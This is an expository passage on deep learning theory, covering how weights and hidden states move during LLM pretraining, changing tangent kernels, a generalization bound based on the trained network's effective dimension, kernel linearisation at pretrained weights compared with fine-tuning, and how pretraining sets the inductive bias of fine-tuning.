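Language models' weights move far from their initial values during training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, trained a GPT model with 124 million weights on web text, using six different optimisers. They measured the cosine of the angle between the initial and trained weights, and did the same for the hidden states, which are the vectors that pass from layer to layer. After 5,000 steps, both had moved substantially with all six optimisers.

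The change in the hidden states is the stronger evidence against lazy training, because the derivative of the output with respect to a layer's weights contains the layer's input as a factor. If the hidden states change direction, the gradient features generally do too, and the kernel at initialisation no longer describes the network.

The same experiments give a reason to doubt that distance in weight space determines the errors. Models trained with different optimisers grew less and less alike in both weights and hidden states, but their losses followed almost the same pattern over the validation text. After 10,000 steps, the loss with Muon was about 0.07 lower than with Adam on nearly every batch, easy or hard. Changing the training data to scientific papers or computer code broke this pattern, even when the optimiser stayed the same.

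### What a fixed kernel misses

A formula that Domingos published in 2020 describes training with a changing kernel. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend it to stochastic training. For the squared loss and very small steps, it is

f(x; θ_T) = f(x; θ₀) − Σᵢ ∫ kₜ(x, xᵢ) eᵢ(t) dt,

where kₜ is the tangent kernel at time t, eᵢ(t) is the error on example i, and the integral runs over the whole of training. If the kernel never changes, it comes out of the integral, and the formula reduces to the minimum-norm prediction. If it does change, each example contributes through the kernel at the times when its error was large. The result is still a weighted sum of similarities between gradients, but it is in general no longer the shortest solution in any feature space that we could have written down before training.

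The noisy 2-XOR data from the section on margins show how much it can matter that a linearised network cannot turn its neurons. The label depends only on the first two of the d input entries and equals √(d−1)(|x₁| − |x₂|). Four ReLU neurons that point in the positive and negative directions of the first two axes can compute it exactly. At a random initialisation in high dimensions, almost no neuron points near those axes, so the linearised network has to build the function from many neurons that respond mainly to irrelevant entries. The power series for the kernel gives an upper bound of about 12.6(d − 1)² on the squared norm this requires.

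Now suppose that training has turned the neurons towards the four useful directions, a quarter of them to each. If we recompute the tangent kernel at these new weights, we can fit every label by changing only the length of each neuron's weight vector, and the squared norm of this change is 16(d − 1). For d = 100, the limit on the squared norm falls from about 123,000 to 1,584. This drop comes from the change in features alone, since the inputs and labels are the same.

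Colin Wei, Lee, Liu and Ma proved that this difference affects how many examples are needed in their 2019 paper on neural networks and their induced kernels. Classifiers based on the initial tangent kernel need the d² examples mentioned earlier, whereas a two-layer network that minimises the logistic loss with a small penalty on its weights needs only on the order of d. With 100 input entries, and ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples against 100. The result for the two-layer network applies to the best possible solution of the penalised problem. They prove that training finds this solution when the network is infinitely wide and trained with a noisy form of gradient descent.

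### A bound from the trained features

The Rademacher bound cannot use the trained network's kernel, because that kernel depends on the labels. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with an argument based on how much the predictions would change if one noisy label were redrawn. If changing any single label hardly affects a model's predictions, the model cannot have memorised much noise.

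Their result applies to a network at a local minimum of the average squared loss plus a ridge penalty ρ. Let μᵢ be the eigenvalues of the trained network's kernel matrix divided by n. If we ignore a correction for the curvature of the network, the sensitivity of the predictions depends on an effective dimension

D = Σᵢ (μᵢ/(μᵢ + ρ))²,

which roughly counts the directions in feature space that are strong enough to outweigh the penalty. For Gaussian noise of variance σ² and an average training loss R, the expected gap between test and training loss is at most

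√(8σ²RD/n) + 2σ²D/n,

with D replaced by its expected value. The number of weights does not appear.

On a synthetic regression problem with 4,096 examples and a network of 51,712 weights, training reduced the effective dimension D from 12.6 at initialisation to 3.52, with the threshold ρ set to about 0.01. For the same training loss, the smaller D cuts the first term of the bound by almost half.

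In four synthetic settings and on two real datasets, California house prices and wine quality, a score of the same form as the bound was between 1.6 and 2.9 times the measured gap on held-out data. For the house prices, the score was 0.137 and the gap was 0.047. Norm bounds rarely come this close, but the comparison does not directly test the theorem. The score sets the noise variance to 1 and uses a threshold that can differ from the actual penalty. The theorem also covers only new labels at the training inputs, whereas the gap was measured on new inputs.

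The theorem also assumes that the selected minimum responds to a changed label as its local curvature predicts. Kharel and colleagues checked this on a network with 20 neurons by gradually changing one label at a time. The predicted response was accurate in 13 of 24 cases, and in six of those the network was not at a true minimum. The other limitation is that D is known only after training, so the bound does not predict which tasks will lead to compact features.

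### Linearising at pretrained weights

Linearising works better around a network that has already learned useful features on other data, and the Rademacher bound still applies there. Wei and colleagues compared three ways of adapting a network trained on ImageNet: linear regression on the outputs of its last hidden layer, regression with its full tangent kernel, and fine-tuning (training all the weights on the new task). The table gives the test error rates.

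| Dataset and network | Last layer only | Tangent kernel | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% |

The tangent kernel closes 66% to 83% of the gap between the last layer and full fine-tuning. A linear model can therefore achieve most of the benefit of fine-tuning on these datasets, although its error rate is still 19% to 56% higher than the fine-tuned network's.

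Wei and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of pretrained kernels shrink more slowly than those of random ones, so the data occupy more directions. Pretraining still lowers the error a great deal, because the target lies more in the leading directions. At the measured rates on CIFAR-100, a hundred times more data would reduce the squared error by about 43% with the pretrained kernel and about 6% with the random one. But even with pretrained features, the norm grows slightly faster than √n, so the norm bound remains uninformative.

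Other researchers rely on the approximation to avoid fine-tuning. Data Shapley values measure how much each training example contributes to a model's accuracy, and computing them directly requires training the model on a very large number of subsets of the data. FreeShap instead fits a ridge regression to each subset, using the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights. It builds on findings by Malladi and colleagues (2023) and others that such regressions can approximate prompt-based fine-tuning of language models. In *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley*, Shin, Rho and Kang (2026) made FreeShap up to 22 times faster by keeping only the leading eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, with comparable results on three tasks. They used FreeShap as the benchmark, so their experiments show that the leading eigenvectors are enough for the kernel method, but don't test how well that method matches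 actual fine-tuning.

Two kernels can provably give identical predictions when fitted to the full dataset and still assign very different values to individual examples. Good test accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a linearised model captures how a network depends on its data.

Whether fine-tuning stays close to the linearisation depends on the weights it starts from. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for diagonal linear networks, in which the coefficient of each input entry is a difference of two products of weights. Training converges to the exact fit to the new task that has the smallest total penalty. A coefficient z adds about z²/(2s) to the penalty if it is small compared with a scale s, and roughly |z|, up to a logarithmic factor, if it is large. When the coefficients are small compared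 with s, training is lazy and the solution minimises a weighted norm. Large coefficients instead lead training to favour solutions with few nonzero coefficients, which is a sign of feature learning.

Pretraining sets the scale s separately for each entry. If both layers start at the same scale and fine-tuning begins with output weights of zero,

s = 2c(1 + √(1 + (β/c)²)),

where c is the overall initial scale and β is the coefficient that the entry had after pretraining. With c = 0.01, an entry that pretraining did not use has s = 0.04, and one with β = 1 has s = 2.02. A small coefficient on the second entry therefore costs about 50 times less than on the first. Pretraining has made it cheap to reuse a feature, just as turning the neurons did for the 2-XOR data.

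Making s large for every entry, for example by resetting the output weights at a large scale, keeps fine-tuning lazy but makes the penalties more equal, so fine-tuning no longer favours the features that were useful in pretraining. Anguita and colleagues found that smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let a network both reuse and refine its pretrained features, which helps when the new task needs only some of them. The same initialisation settings also affected test accuracy in residual networks trained on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of house numbers, and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic.
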